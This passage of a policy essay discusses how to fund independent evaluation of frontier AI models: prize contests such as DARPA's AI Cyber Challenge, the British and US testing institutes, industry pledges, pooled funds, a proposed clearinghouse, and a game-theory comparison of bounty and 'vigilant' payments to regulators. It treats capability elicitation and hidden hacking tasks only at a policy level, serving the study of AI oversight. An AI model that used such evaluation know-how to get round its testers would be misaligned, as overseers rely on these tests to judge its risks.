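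Some non-profits also campaign for AI safety, and alarming results help their cause. Some criteria in Palisade's misalignment bounty concerned public appeal. Such criteria are reasonable in a programme meant to educate people, but an operator measuring what a model can do should leave them out.

### A government prize that worked

The AI Cyber Challenge is the strongest evidence that a government can run a contest of this kind. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, with support from AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The contest rewarded defence, but much of the work was elicitation, because teams had to build scaffolds that got more out of existing models.

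DARPA announced $29.5 million in prizes. Seven small companies received $1 million each to get started. About 40 teams then competed in a semifinal. The seven finalists won $2 million each, and the top three in the final shared $8.5 million. This design combined open entry with money for teams that could not afford to work for months on the chance of a prize.

In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152.

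DARPA was mainly paying for the tools, so the prize money per flaw, about $410,000 for each of the 72, is a poor measure of value. The finalists agreed to release the tools as open source, so other people can now use them at closer to the running cost. DARPA could publish them because they repair flaws as well as find them. A government would find it harder to justify publishing a scaffold that only attacks.

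The challenge provides less information about individual models, because teams chose which models to use and combined them. It has also ended, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could not repeat it from its own budget. The prizes came to almost three times the $10 million a year that Congress allocates to CAISI.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AISI is the best-equipped government institute for the job. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press later put CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The two ratios are closer than they look, because Transformer counted half of a $10 million loan in CAISSI's funding for the year. Both imply that AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

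AISI has already bought tests from outsiders, sponsored a Gray Swan contest and studied how computing budgets affect results. It also has influence within government, partly because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. That closeness helps AISI draw attention to a dangerous result, but could also make it harder to publish one that embarrasses ministers. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on American companies being willing to share their models.

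CAISSI has skilled staff, but it has lost much of its independence. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director after four days. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers, including Sean Cairncross, who had helped to halt the centre's publications. This plan is consistent with the 8 November report that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

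A White House official defended the move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. The argument is serious, because CAISSI's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Fable and Mythos, and officials closer to the president might have more influence. But entrants and the public also need to know that results will be published even when they are politically inconvenient, and CAISSI cannot currently promise that.

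Congress could give the centre more protection. Transformer describes a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and allow it $20 million a year, and a broader draft that would authorise $100 million. The larger sum would be enough for a substantial contest programme. With either sum, the White House could still withhold results unless the law also required publication.

The government could instead take a smaller part in contests that other organisations run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that tests models on "blind" datasets, which the developers have not seen. A government body could keep such datasets secret while a contest platform recruited the entrants. If the platform published its own results, officials could not halt the whole programme by silencing one office.

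### The pledges of autumn 2026

The question of who should pay became urgent after the summer's incidents. On 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page voluntary accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. The companies agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but his administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

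Auditors quickly criticised this arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the provision for independent assessment a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market must keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in auditing and would gain from rules that favour established firms. But the danger they describe is real, because a developer that can choose any evaluator has a reason to choose an undemanding one.

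Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Anthropic pays its first evaluator, Accenture, directly because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding method and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. METR and other non-profits plan to use their own money to test parts of the arrangement.

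An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. Entrants in a contest that uses a public model do not need the staff's cooperation.

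In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would be long enough for a serious contest if the developer gave entrants access to the stronger model. Like the accord and the companies' pledges, the proposal is mainly about appointed evaluators, so supporters of open contests would have to argue for including contests.

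### Separating the money from the choice of tester

Several proposals would let developers pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay about $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

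Koivula and Tlaie compare the present system to the audits of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor overlooked signs of fraud while also earning large consulting fees from the company. They would require assessors to rotate between companies, and they warn about assessors who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one later. These precautions matter even if a fund pays the assessors, because the fund removes only the direct payment from developers.

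The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set up the fund. Participation would be voluntary, at least at first, so a company could leave after a bad assessment. Linking payments to spending makes the fund grow with the industry, but a fall in AI investment would also reduce the money for testing, perhaps just when companies were tempted to cut corners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with more authority. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning the auditors matters most, because an auditor who does not need to win the developer's favour has less reason to approve a dangerous model.

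The closest American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Compulsory fees on companies and brokers provide $306.0 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026). But the SEC approves the budget and cut the fees by 18.4% that year, so even compulsory fees do not protect a body from the government of the day. Companies also still choose their own auditors, which the clearinghouse would not allow.

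The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers can choose whether to join and pay the fee. Careful developers would have the least reason to fear joining, but a reckless one could stay out and save the money. The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A new federal clearinghouse would have the same problem unless Congress found a way to protect its independence.

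Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose an international consortium of developers and evaluators that would accredit the evaluators and divide the work among them. Several organisations would examine each frontier model, because no single one is likely to find everything. The researchers consider keeping evaluators anonymous so that a developer could not punish them, but doubt this would work in such a small field. Prices would also have to be fixed, which could conflict with competition law.

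Nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). That shows some demand for an international scheme, but it is much harder to agree on who may inspect an American or Chinese company's best model.

Under another proposal, the government would set safety targets and license private organisations to check whether developers met them. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes a role for such organisations, and California has passed laws to set standards for them and register auditors. Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped to draft the federal bill, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this approach would combine public accountability with private technical skill. Its chief executive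 accepts that without government oversight, verifiers could approve everything to keep their customers.

### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

Licensed regulators need a reason to look hard for danger. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to argue that paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch would fail to provide one.

In their model, a private regulator can be careful, which costs it 1 unit, or careless, in which case it detects nothing. AI companies see which it has chosen before they decide how safe to be. The government can offer a "bounty incentive", which it pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it can offer a "vigilant incentive", which it always pays but takes back if the government finds that the regulator missed something.

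The table shows what a regulator earns in the main example, where the payment is 1.2 units and a careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

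The top row matters most to the argument. If companies behave well whenever a competent regulator is watching, that regulator catches nobody and loses the money it spent on being careful. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. Regulators therefore become careless, and companies become unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its payment even when it catches nobody, so it makes a profit if the payment exceeds the cost of being careful.

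The vigilant incentive does not always work. If every company is safe regardless, careless regulators earn more, and their complacency can let unsafe behaviour return. Regulators also earn no more by being careful if every company is unsafe regardless. According to Bova and colleagues, a much larger payment could fix this, but it would also encourage heavy regulation where the risks are low.

The model simplifies a great deal. It simulates 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learn by copying successful rivals, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they may plan further ahead. But the argument about the top row requires only that companies can observe how careful a regulator is and change their behaviour in response, not that they learn by copying.

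Elicitation bounties are less exposed to this problem, because an ability does not vanish from a trained model when a skilled team enters a contest. Many entrants also have other uses for their tools, so they don't depend on winning. The argument applies more strongly to Breslav's plan for a permanent industry of evaluators who live on bounties. Permanent evaluators need a regular fee, because if developers learned to find most problems first, businesses that relied on bounties could close, and their skills would be missing when a new kind of model arrived.

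A vigilant incentive also needs somebody to discover what the regulator missed, and an open contest could do that. Suppose a licensed auditor reports that a model can solve 40% of a set of hidden hacking tasks, and contest entrants then reach 75% with the same model and a similar computing budget. The government could reclaim part of the auditor's fee, though it should not if the entrants had spent ten times as much on computing as the auditor's contract allowed. This penalty would give auditors a reason to hold their own contests before signing a report.

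### Which proposals suit open contests

It makes sense to accredit auditors who see trade secrets or unreleased models, but requiring accreditation for entrants would defeat the purpose of an open contest. A clearinghouse could instead accredit the contest's operator, by checking its scoring, security and independence from sponsors, and leave entry open.

| Proposal | Who would choose the testers | Use for open contests | Use for appointed auditors |
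|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Good, because it could pay for prizes and task-writing | Good, with rotation between companies |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from an accredited list | Limited to accrediting operators | Good if developers join |
| International consortium | The consortium, according to expertise | Could steer volunteers to neglected models and share findings | Good if countries agree on access |
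| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from licensed firms | Contests could check the regulators' work | Good if the government can detect failures |
| Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department | Could rerun winning scaffolds on restricted models | Best for classified tests |

The last row comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It criticises the executive order of June 2026 because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money because their government contracts restrict outside work. These centres could not hold open contests on classified tasks, but they could run an outsider's scaffold in a secure building and return a score.

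A pooled fund is the most promising source of money for open contests, because it can pay an unknown winner as easily as an established firm. It would work best if separate organisations ran the contest, held the hidden tasks and provided the money. The operator could then recruit entrants without knowing the answers, and a developer could contribute to the fund without choosing the tasks or the winner. This separation would also cause delays and disputes, so the three organisations would need to agree in advance on who had the final say.

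Funding does not guarantee good design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a developer could cite a contest that found no problems as proof that its model is safe. The funder should therefore make a full report of unsuccessful attempts a condition of payment.

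### Would established contests need little money?

Petrov and Volkov suggest that AI tracks in hacking contests could become almost self-sustaining once they were popular. The NeuroGrid contest gives this idea some support. Its organiser, Hack The Box, had its own commercial reasons to run it and already knew how to write the challenges. The contest attracted 120 active AI teams, and entrants did much of the work for little or no pay.

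The argument holds only if organisers would write the challenges anyway, entrants use public models, and each team pays for its own computing. A programme that informed government decisions would have to pay to create new hidden tasks for each round and to run the agents itself.

A rough budget shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an operator holds four contests a year, each with 30 new tasks and 50 entries.

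| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | £3,000–£15,000 each, as AISI expected to pay, at $1.30 to the pound | $0.5–2.3 million |
| Running agents | Five runs per task at $10 each, the average AISI reported for 50 million tokens | $0.3 million |
| Prizes | $60,000 per contest | $0.2 million |
| Staff | Six people at $200,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Total | | $2.2–4.1 million |

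Prizes make up only 6–11% of the total, so Palisade's $7,500 is a poor guide to what a permanent programme would cost. The budget leaves out legal advice, insurance and the entrants' own time. More entrants would not reduce most of these costs and would raise some, since every extra entry has to be run and checked.

Such a programme would still be cheap for the industry. The smallest annual contribution that Koivula and Tlaie propose for a single company, about $10 million, would pay for at least two years of it. Each year of the programme would take between a fifth and two fifths of CAISSI's annual appropriation. Seed money could start a public leaderboard, as Palisade hoped, but an operator that governments rely on needs a funder that commits for several years and keeps paying when the results are unwelcome.
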